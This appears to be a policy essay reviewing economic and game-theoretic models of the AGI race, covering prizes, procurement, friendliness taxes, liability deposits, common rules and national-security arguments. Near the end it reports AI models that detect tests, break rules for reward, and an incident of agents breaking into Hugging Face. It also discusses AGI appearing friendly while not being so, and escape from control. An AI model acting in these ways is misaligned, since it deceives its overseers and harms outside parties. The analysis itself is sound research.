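(The paper's own formula for the chance of AGI with a second prize would give 0.50 here. That is team 1's expected winnings from both prizes together. Its chance of AGI is 0.4 × 5 / 6, or 0.33.)

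The second prize therefore makes AGI more likely. Naudé and Dimitri accept this and say it makes public control more urgent. They favour the prize anyway because they expect greater investment to produce a better and friendlier AGI. But their model has no variable for safety, so this expectation is an assumption. A lab could spend the extra money on testing or on more chips to finish sooner.

They also suggest that raising the amount of research needed to compete would make capability matter more in the race. If so, the model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict less danger, because teams would gain less by cutting corners. This is plausible, but neither paper shows that bigger budgets have that effect. In Armstrong's model, teams get their capability by luck and can't buy more of it.

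A better argument for second prizes, which Naudé and Dimitri don't make, is that a lab has less to fear from losing if it expects to earn something even when a rival builds AGI. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would amount to lower enmity. If there are two teams that don't know anyone's capability, and the highest capability is 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. However, if the prize also drew two more teams into the race, the risk would return to 50%. Limiting the prize to labs already in the race would avoid this, but it would also protect them from competition.

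The market already pays intermediate prizes so large that a government would have to offer a great deal of money to change how much the leading labs invest. The government might do better to attach safety conditions to money it already plans to spend on AI.

### Procurement of friendly AI

Naudé and Dimitri would pay the second prize through public procurement of innovation, in which a government buys something that doesn't yet exist or isn't yet widely sold. A health ministry might order a system that can diagnose rare diseases, which would need advanced AI but not AGI. As the buyer, the ministry could require constraints in the design.

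The paper takes two kinds of constraint from the philosopher David Chalmers. Internal constraints concern the AI's program, such as its values, how much autonomy it gets, and whether it may have goals of its own. External constraints concern its relations with people. For example, a buyer could favor AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, or ask a developer to run a system first in a virtual world isolated from ours. Chalmers thought this isolation would be very difficult to ensure and might be impossible.

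Procurement could also pay for complementary inventions, such as technology that enhances human intelligence. In a shorter article for general readers, Naudé and Dimitri add that procurement could help with the high sunk costs of research into friendly AI, meaning money a developer can't recover if the project fails. They also hope procurement would improve public knowledge of AI and give more people access to the tools.

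The main hope in the paper is that government buyers could coordinate the search for AGI and prevent excessive competition. European law already allows an "innovation partnership", in which a public authority and the firms it selects agree to develop a new product together. The model includes procurement only as the money for the second prize, not as a way to coordinate research or form partnerships. Judging whether public buyers are good at specifying and checking such products requires evidence about how procurement works in practice.

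Coordination could also make the race more dangerous, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs that share information but still compete usually take more risks. Naudé and Dimitri quote this finding and note that procurement may make AI research more open, but they don't resolve the conflict. A joint project that replaced several competitors would reduce the number of teams, which is usually safer, but a procurement programme that only showed each lab how far the others had got might do harm.

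### Whether AGI is a public good

Naudé and Dimitri also argue for procurement on the grounds that AGI is a public good of the "single best effort" kind. The term comes from the economist Scott Barrett, who classified global public goods by what their supply depends on. One country could deflect an asteroid and save everyone, so asteroid defence depends on the single best effort. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries, and the non-use of nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint.

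If AGI is like asteroid defence, one capable country or coalition could supply it for the whole world. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that a government coalition, such as the European Union, should lead its development instead of leaving it to private companies. They acknowledge that this would amount to nationalising AGI, but see that as an advantage because it might reduce the danger of misuse and stop private monopolies from taking all the gains.

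The article they cite for this classification, by the AI Impacts research project on the future of AI (2016), is more cautious. It considers a world in which governments lead the development of superintelligence. It puts only the technical problems, such as keeping the AI under control, in the single-best-effort class, and expects governments to seriously attempt them only if they aren't racing. It treats stopping a country from keeping the benefits for itself as a matter of mutual restraint, as with nuclear weapons. If so, one government's best effort could do more harm than good, because others would see it as a threat and hurry to build their own superintelligence.

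The public-good argument is also hard to reconcile with a winner-takes-all race. The owner of an AGI could refuse to let anyone else use it, which nobody can do with street light. In the model, the race is worth entering only because the winner can exclude the loser. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many people can share but that its owner can withhold. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that restrictions on the international transfer of AI technology already exclude some countries.

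Blomquist and colleagues focus on safety, which better fits the definition of a public good. Countries, like labs, are tempted to let others pay for safety research. A great power might still find it worthwhile to fund much of the work alone. But some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a government that fears a rival may not want to publish it.

A coalition could make AGI into something like a public good by promising to share it. If the promise were believable, it would be a good reason to trust the coalition with the work. Without such a promise, a European AGI project would be another competitor in the race. Since the public benefits would depend on the promise, governments would need to settle how to make it binding before they paid for the project.

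### A tax that falls as AGI becomes friendlier

Naudé and Dimitri also propose that the government announce a tax on whichever team builds AGI. Officials would give the AGI a friendliness score, f, between 0 and 1, and set the tax rate at 1 − f. The tax would range from nothing for a perfectly friendly AGI to the whole prize for the least friendly one.

The tax lowers a team's coefficient, so the team invests less or drops out. In the example, team 1 drops out at a rate of 75% and team 2 at 80%. Taxing both teams at the same rate can also change which one leads. Above about 67%, team 2 has the higher coefficient because it needs less investment to get started.

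A tax linked to friendliness could make use of this effect. Suppose officials expect team 1's AGI to score 0.5 for friendliness and team 2's to score 0.9. Team 1 faces a tax of 50% and team 2 a tax of 10%, which gives them coefficients of 1 and 1.75. Team 2 replaces team 1 as the only investor. The chance of AGI hardly changes, at 0.31, but the team that builds it will probably be the safer one. Teams can't choose how friendly to make their AGI in this model, but if they could, the tax would give them a reason to make it friendlier.

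The same effect becomes a danger if only one country has the tax. Suppose team 2 is abroad and pays nothing, while team 1 pays 50%. Team 2 takes team 1's place and builds AGI with probability 0.32, compared with 0.30 for team 1 without the tax. The government has made AGI slightly more likely and lost its influence over the team building it. If both teams pay, the probability falls to 0.20. Few countries have labs that could plausibly build AGI, so an agreement to tax it wouldn't need many members. But the United States and China would both have to join, and each would have to believe that the other was collecting the tax.

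*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a possible answer that doesn't need every country's consent. A coalition of democracies would require AI services to meet safety standards that outsiders can verify for access to its markets, and use border measures against uncertified services. Foreign developers selling there would then face the same conditions as domestic ones. This could work well if the main prize is sales, but it gives the coalition much less influence over a government that wants AGI for its armed forces.

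Officials would also need to measure friendliness, and no one knows how to do this reliably for an AGI. Naudé and Dimitri warn that an AGI might appear friendly when it isn't, so officials who score it before release may be fooled. They could wait for evidence of harm, but then the tax may come too late. An owner whose technology could dominate the world might refuse to pay, and the worst kind of disaster would leave no one alive to collect the tax. The tax can help only if labs expect a fairly accurate score and change their plans long before they reach AGI.

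A government could instead tax acceleration, which is easier to observe. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes such a fee. In its model, AI becomes safer the longer a developer researches safety before deployment, but a deal between two developers speeds both of them up, so without a fee their cooperation can increase the expected damage. This is another reason to doubt that coordination through procurement would reduce the danger by itself.

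Naudé and Dimitri suggest combining a high tax on unfriendly AGI with procurement of a friendly one. In their model the tax acts like a negative second prize, so the two policies can cancel each other out. In the last row of the table, a 50% tax on both teams and a second prize of 0.4 give the same chance of AGI as no policy. The reasons for the two policies also conflict, because the prize is supposed to improve quality by increasing investment, while a general tax helps only by reducing it.

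The combination makes more sense if a lab can choose between projects. Half of team 1's expected income would come from the lesser prize, so it would have more reason to work on useful systems that fall short of AGI. The model can't represent that choice because each team has only one kind of investment, which serves both goals. Real labs may not have a clear choice either, since the same research often improves today's products and brings AGI closer.

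### Patents on what an AGI invents

An AGI might produce its own inventions, and if its owner could patent them all, the owner would in effect own a source of future patents. Naudé and Dimitri think governments should change patent law and the legal status of such inventions to make the race less risky. They leave the details to later research and mention that some people doubt AI will ever produce truly original inventions.

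They expect strong patent protection to draw more teams into the race, but this doesn't follow from their model. If patents make the prize a quarter larger for everyone, team 1's coefficient rises from 3 to 4 and team 2's from 2 to about 2.6. Team 1 is still the only investor, but it spends more, and the chance of AGI rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

Weaker patents would therefore work like a tax on every team. They would avoid the problem of measuring friendliness, but for the same reason they couldn't reward a lab for being careful. Their advantage over a tax that only domestic companies pay is that they would also affect foreign labs that wanted protection in the country, since each country decides which patents are valid in its own market. But weaker patents might not reduce the prize by much, because a lab that couldn't patent a battery designed by its AGI could keep the recipe secret and sell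 the batteries.

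## What newer models say about fewer rivals, more money and common rules

Naudé and Dimitri's model has no variable for safety, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and never react to each other. Real labs fund safety and speed from the same budget, and they can watch their rivals over months. Several models from 2026 include one or the other of these features. These models are relevant to whether a government should want fewer AI companies, whether it should fund them, and how much a rule for all companies would add to one company's restraint.

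### Paying for speed and safety from one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down, which makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. One reason is that a firm's work on its own AGI's safety matters only if that firm wins, so a firm with one chance in ten of winning has less reason to pay for it than a firm with an even chance.

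When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being worth 100 to the firm that builds it and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. The winner can expect 50 − 100 = −50, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −100, because it still faces the catastrophe and has no chance of the gain, so it stays in the race.

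Dziuda gives this explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It would explain why company heads warn of disaster while spending billions to build AGI, and why they ask for rules that bind every firm. Those calls for rules could be both sincere and self-interested.

The effect of extra money depends on the same critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In a small field, they can also make it safer, presumably because a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of the money on protecting that gain. Above the critical number, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. A subsidy for chips could therefore help an industry of two labs and harm an industry of ten, and a cap on chips could do the reverse.

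Dziuda suggests that governments might first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because a subsidy open to everyone could attract enough new entrants to exceed the critical number. Officials can't find that number by counting labs, because it must depend on how bad a catastrophe would be and how well safety spending works. Estimates of both differ enormously.

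In this model, a firm that could credibly commit to caution would also help, because its rivals would slow down in response. A government could use this effect by entering a public project that puts safety first. The project might win, and even if it didn't, its caution would ease the pressure on private labs. But it would also add a competitor, and if ministers later told it to hurry because a foreign rival was close, its caution would no longer offset the added competition.

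### Why a racing lab refuses a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. The model covers a takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. It spends 5% of its compute on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

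Slower development gives safety research more time to make each new level of AI less dangerous, but it also means living longer with AI that is already dangerous. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay lowers the total risk.

Suppose that three equally advanced labs are racing and one of them considers finishing a month later. The delay would cost it money in two ways:

- It would receive its earnings a month later. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, this costs 0.25% of what it expects to earn.
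- It would be less likely to win the prize, meaning the extra profit that goes to the market leader. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, so the delay would cut its chance of winning from 33.3% to 31.7%. The prize makes up half of the industry's value, which makes this loss worth about 2.5% of the lab's expected earnings.

The total cost is 2.75%. In return, the lab gets a lower risk of losing everything in a catastrophe. But each lab's AI produces only a third of the danger, so one lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month is worth at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, in reduced hazard when everyone takes it. (Hazard here is the monthly risk added up over the takeoff. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 8.3% means a cut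 of 0.083 in that total.)

In general, a racing lab accepts a month's delay if the reduction in hazard is at least:

N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and p is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5, this gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%.

Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes and each lab gets the protection from all three delays. Each loses only the 0.25% from waiting for the money. Labs that refuse to delay a month on their own unless it cuts hazard by 8.3% would therefore do well to accept the delay as a group for one thirty-third of that reduction. Gan's rule maximises the labs' own joint profit, so this result doesn't require them to care about anyone else.

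### What a rule for everyone adds

Gan's calculations give these results:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
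| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one lab alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring. Even a promise by all three wouldn't hold without enforcement, since each could gain by speeding up again.

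Rivals might not slow down when one lab does. In Gan's model with three labs, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are therefore more optimistic than Gan about the effect of one firm's example.

Unlike a speed limit, safety audits don't slow the race. The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to audits but doesn't limit how fast they go. Gan models a strong version of these audits by raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every lab's compute. The labs then put the remaining 75% into capability research, leaving no compute to serve customers. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, so audits could be well worth having, but the same safety effort under a common rule would bring the risk down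 to 4%.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as illustrations. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and then sets the value of a head start so that they would choose to spend that much. The model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it can't show that they are doing so.

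If the assumed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab needs a 1.7% reduction in hazard to accept a month's delay, about seven times the reduction required under the common rule. The rule then lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the assumed risk is 75%.

The best remedy may also change with the assumed risk. At 75%, competition for the prize explains most of the gap between racing and the common rule. At 25%, most of the gap comes, on average, from each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others, which suggests making labs pay for that danger. Below about 12%, the model can't produce a 50% research share, because labs would go faster than that even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%. The researchers weren't asked about a takeoff at full speed, which should be riskier, but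 their answers still make the model's starting point contestable.

A rule that leaves 0.06% of compute for capability research would almost stop that research. In the model, the labs lose little from this, partly because their compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and partly because the model leaves out the income they earn from customers along the way. Real investors might not keep paying for data centres that produced few new AI models. The 12-month version of the rule looks more feasible, but the risk under it is still 47%.

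Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace they would keep under common rules if each published its discoveries immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry that openness speeds up AI. The finding depends on complete and immediate publication. A lab that waited a few months before publishing would keep its head start for those months, and foreign labs could read the results without sharing their own.

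### How a shared catastrophe can fail to deter

The severity of a catastrophe may not deter even a lab that would certainly suffer from it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers the end of a race, when two players can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

In the earlier example, AGI is worth 100 and has a 50% chance of being safe, and each player loses 200 if it isn't. If deploying it also costs 10, the leader can expect 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the follower −100, so leading is better by 40. If each player instead lost 2,000 in a catastrophe, the leader could expect −960 and the follower −1,000, and the difference would still be 40. Both players suffer equally from a catastrophe, so its size cancels out when they compare leading with following.

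In symbols, the two payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S) × q × V − (1 − q) × D − I
- Follower: S × q × V − (1 − q) × D

V is the value of AGI, q is the chance that it is safe, D is each player's loss from a catastrophe, I is the cost of deployment and S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out and the payoffs are equal when V = I / (q × (1 − 2S)).

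In the example, a player will deploy an AGI worth more than 20. But the leader breaks even only if AGI is worth 220, and the two players together break even only if it is worth 420. Tan calls the range from 20 to 220 the "suicide region" because players there rush to deploy an AGI that they expect to leave them worse off. A larger catastrophe widens the range by raising its upper end. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* adds that, if the winner takes everything, the range exists whenever the expected loss from catastrophe is above zero.

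Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's are in even greater danger. Suppose one of them thinks that its AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. By deploying first it avoids a 10% greater chance of losing 200, which is worth 20 to it. That is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. The more it feared a catastrophe, the more eager it would be to go first. (By the same reasoning, a player that thought its rival was more careful would hold back, but AI companies rarely say this about each other.)

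### Liability and a share for the loser

Tan proposes two remedies that make the leader's position less attractive or the follower's more attractive. One is liability, under which a government could require a developer to pay a large deposit before deploying AGI and keep the money if the developer deploys without an independent safety certificate. The government would collect the deposit beforehand because a penalty after deployment might come too late.

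Only the leader risks the deposit, so the deposit doesn't cancel out. In the example, a deposit of 100 raises the value at which players deploy from 20 to 120. A deposit of 400, twice each player's loss in a catastrophe, raises that value to 420, the point at which the two players together break even. Tan admits that no company could deposit twice the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit still has some effect.

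Under the proposal, anyone who deploys without a certificate loses the deposit, whatever happens afterwards, but in the formula the deposit is lost only when the AGI is unsafe. The two match only if the certifiers refuse exactly those systems that would have caused a catastrophe, so liability depends on the same ability to measure safety as Naudé and Dimitri's tax.

The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, in which AI developers commit to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. A small share has little effect. If the follower gets 25%, players deploy at 40 instead of 20, and reaching 420 takes a share of about 48%. Combining a deposit of 100 with a 25% share raises the value to 240, more than either does alone.

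A promise to share the prize also has to be believable. A company can sign a contract to share its profits, but a country that expects its rival to gain military dominance may doubt that the rival would then keep its word. Prize-sharing therefore looks more useful between companies than between great powers, though Tan mainly has great powers in mind.

### When greater danger makes restraint stable

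*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a different conclusion from Tan's about the size of the danger. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The RAND report covers the choice before a race starts, while Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other is speeding up.

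The example can produce both results. This table shows what one player can expect, if each has an even chance of deploying first when both rush:

| What happens | A catastrophe costs each player 50 | A catastrophe costs each player 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| This player rushes and its rival holds back | 15 | −60 |
| Both rush | −5 | −80 |
| Its rival rushes and this player holds back | −25 | −100 |

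If the loss from a catastrophe is 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by rushing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither deployed. If the loss is 200, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a player does better by holding back if its rival does too.

The size of the catastrophe matters when a player compares the first and second rows, which it can do only if it believes that holding back might lead to nobody deploying AGI. Tan compares only the second and fourth rows, which differ by 40 in both columns, so the size of the catastrophe seems not to matter.

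The disagreement affects how governments should use evidence of danger. If they are still deciding whether to race, a frightening accident or convincing safety research could change their choice. If each is sure that the other will deploy within weeks, Tan expects such warnings to fail unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for instance by introducing liability. Governments will therefore probably find it easier to agree on restraint early, when the evidence of danger is weaker.

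*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds both patterns in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is unwelcome, since people often hope that countries will learn to cooperate by dealing with each other year after year. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop the spread of AGI appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both, such as misuse or loss of control.

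### Restraint when rivals can hide their progress

A firm has a better reason to hold back if it can see whether its rival is doing the same, and respond if it isn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

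In one of the paper's examples, safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The outcome depends on how this compares with the hazard of racing:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race, and both are better off than if they had kept pace with safety.
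- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and restraint are both stable. The firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If it is above 1, restraint is stable and constant racing isn't. A leading firm then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Greater danger deters racing in this model because only the leading firm's AI creates danger, so a leader that slows down immediately makes itself safer. In Tan's model, holding back does not reduce the danger, because the player's rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous AGI.

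Restraint becomes harder if firms can see only the models their rivals have released, because a firm can race in secret until its new models come out and keep the lead it has built up. In the middle range, restraint lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. If the hazard in the example is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 lets restraint survive a delay about seven times as long. Labs could let rivals learn of their progress sooner by having an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal work and report on it. Such evaluators would help in this way even if they found nothing unsafe, but they would have to tell rivals how far a lab has got.

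*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, or neither firm trusts the other to be rational, both may race until disaster. But with moderate trust, faster news can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to let the other stop first and loses less by waiting if it will find out quickly. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

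Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise risk. Countries that learn they are far apart have less reason to take chances, while those that learn the race is close may take more, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Information is most likely to help if a lab can use it to respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

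### Which results depend on the model

In all of these models, competitors can end up taking more risk than they would choose together, except in the low-risk case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms race because all of them benefit. Someone who thinks the danger is slight can therefore accept the models and still oppose a common rule.

The case for a rule that binds every lab is stronger than the case for relying on one careful lab. Gan finds that one careful lab achieves about a quarter as much as such a rule, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model it can't end the race alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect more from one firm's commitment, but only if its rivals believe it. Gan leaves open whether a rule could bind foreign labs, and a rule that didn't might achieve far less.

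Having fewer rivals usually helps, including in Gan's calculations where each new lab adds its own danger. However, two rivals are enough for a damaging race in every model here. Mergers that reduced five labs to two could lower the risk without ending the race. A merger into one lab would end the race but create a monopoly over AGI.

Tying less of the reward to winning helps in both Tan's model and Gan's. In Gan's, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's value lowers the labs' research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that when two firms suffer less from each other's progress, they are less likely to race against their joint interest but more likely to find racing profitable for both.

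Other results each come from a single model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra money changes from helpful to harmful as the field grows, and Gan finds that full publication would slow labs to the pace of a common rule. Tan's claim that the size of a catastrophe doesn't matter holds only when each player is sure the other will deploy anyway.

The case for delay also assumes that safety knowledge improves during it. In Gan's model, without that improvement, labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule, because delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous AI. A government that wants to slow the race therefore needs evidence that safety research will progress in the extra time, and may have to fund the research itself.

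## National security as a reason for the state to join the race

In the models above, losing the race means losing a prize. A government may fear a worse outcome, in which the winner can give orders to everyone else. A defence ministry therefore probably wouldn't be content with the profitable second place that might satisfy shareholders.

People who want the state to secure the lead rely on four claims:

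1. AGI would give the country that controls it great military and economic power.
2. The first country to build AGI would keep its lead long enough to use it, or would pull further ahead.
3. A hostile rival with that power would misuse it.
4. The state can improve its country's chance of coming first without creating a danger as bad as the one it wants to avoid.

The fourth claim often goes unstated. Without it, the other three show only that losing would be terrible, so someone could accept them all and still conclude that the state should try to stop the race.

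The security argument for racing doesn't depend on the threat being certain. A government that saw a 5% chance of permanent domination by an enemy might reasonably spend a great deal to halve it. But a 5% chance of losing control of AI should be taken just as seriously, so a small chance of disaster isn't enough by itself to settle whether to race or hold back.

### How AGI could turn into national power

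In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president. Stokes assumes that AGI will emerge and asks how it would change the balance of power between the United States and China. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) lists his five channels: faster growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and wider political effects. Losing control of AI systems could weaken a country, and the country leading the race may be the most exposed to that risk.

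The most alarming military possibility is that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can deter an attack as long as some of its weapons would survive to strike back, which is why navies hide missiles in submarines. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find those submarines and mobile launchers on land, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Whoever controlled such a system could then threaten a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. James Fearon, the sceptic cited earlier, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. The defender has the easier task because it needs only a few weapons to survive, so an attacker would have to find nearly all of them.

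Stokes himself doesn't think the first country to reach AGI would automatically be supreme, since it would still have to turn the technology into growth, influence and military strength. Matan Chorev of RAND, interviewed in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, expects great powers to find this harder than they hoped because they will still depend on others for resources, markets and other inputs. The United States, for example, relies on chips from Taiwan.

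This objection is much weaker for hacking than for anything that has to be physically built. A country could use a new cyberweapon within hours, on computers it already owns. The first claim is therefore most convincing for power that consists of software.

### How long a lead would last

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that analysts disagree about whether rivals could quickly imitate a breakthrough or would find it increasingly slow and costly to catch up. A rival that can't match the leader's research may be able to take the results.

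One method is adversarial distillation, in which a developer gains unauthorised access to a rival's model, collects its answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) presents research by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum, who say Chinese developers use this method to get around their shortage of chips. An American lab could defend itself by keeping its best model private, but would lose the sales.

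Keeping a model private doesn't stop spies from stealing it. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. However, a thief still needs compute to run the stolen model. If the owner has ten times as many chips, it can run roughly ten times as many copies, and if those copies do useful AI research, the owner may have a better model before the thief has gained much from the old one.

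A lead in AI could also grow. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. One argument is that growth would keep speeding up after AGI. Suppose two economies start out equal, and an economy with AGI doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three. If one country gets AGI a year before the other, its economy is twice as large when the second country gets it. Nine months later it is nearly five times as large. If each economy instead doubled once a year after getting AGI, the first would stay twice as large.

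The example leaves out what the second country might do in the meantime, such as copying the technology, trading with the leader or using force, which Forethought also sets aside. So the second claim is plausible if AGI speeds up its own improvement and the leader can keep it secret, but doubtful if either condition fails. A government that accepts the claim should worry about theft before it pays for more speed, because if a spy steals the model, the rival also gets the AGI that the government paid for to gain a six-month lead.

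### What a rival would do, and the threats that have no rival behind them

The third claim doesn't require China's leaders to want to rule the world. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) explains that American analysts already fear Beijing will use force to take Taiwan. A large lead in AI could make an attack look less risky. A democracy may also have better safeguards against its own leaders abusing AGI.

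But Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and they would not accept American good intentions as an answer. Rendall and colleagues expect any state to want AI that serves its own interests rather than humanity's. The third claim therefore gives both countries a reason to race.

A rival's lead is only one of the dangers of AGI. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five hard problems for national security: "wonder weapons" that bring a sudden military advantage, broader shifts in power between countries, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people without expert training, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states.

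Developing AGI first would help a state with wonder weapons and probably with the balance of power. It would do little about terrorists, who need an AI good enough to help them build a weapon, whoever developed it first. Remler makes a related argument in another CNAS report, *Red Lines*, that American officials should measure how dangerous Chinese models are in absolute terms instead of concentrating on how far behind they are.

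Mitre warns against a strategy that focuses on only one of the five problems. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he says a new Manhattan Project makes perfect sense to someone who cares only about being in the lead, but it might provoke China into racing too. A moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but might let another country get ahead.

### Whether haste would defeat its own purpose

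If AGI could defeat the armed forces of a superpower, it could also defeat those of the country that built it. A US government that expects AGI to be powerful enough to dominate China therefore also has reason to fear losing control of the technology.

Nobody yet knows how to rule out a superintelligence escaping human control. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers can reward an AI for what it does but know little about why it does it, so it may behave differently after release. Some current models can tell when they are being tested, and some knowingly break rules to get a reward. The evidence includes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this shows that a superintelligence would escape. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the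 danger was large or that there was none.

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries have an equal chance of building AGI first, and that there is a 10% chance that humans lose control of it, whoever builds it. One country can raise its chance of winning to 60% by hurrying, but both would then test less, making loss of control more likely. If its government considers losing control as bad as a rival's victory, hurrying is worthwhile only while the chance of losing control stays below 25%. If it considers losing control twice as bad, the limit falls to about 16%.

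Advocates of racing make the good point that a country with a large lead can use some of that time for safety work before the final step to AGI. But this works only if the country does slow down, and its officials would have to do so when AGI seemed closest and their intelligence about the rival was probably poor.

Haste could also lead to war before anyone reaches AGI. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles and aircraft, so both sides might think they would win. AI-controlled weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. David Frelinger's *AGI Rideout* (RAND, 2026) adds that countries become unpredictable when they act on what they expect AGI to do later. One of them might attack to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

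### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, tries to turn this fear into a source of stability. In their summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they argue that a race for dominance endangers every state. A country that built such an AI would threaten the others whether or not it kept control of it, so the others have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and if every country expects this, none will try to build one.

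They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare it with mutually assured destruction, which discouraged the nuclear powers from attacking one another. The timing differs, however, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to carry out sabotage before its rival finishes.

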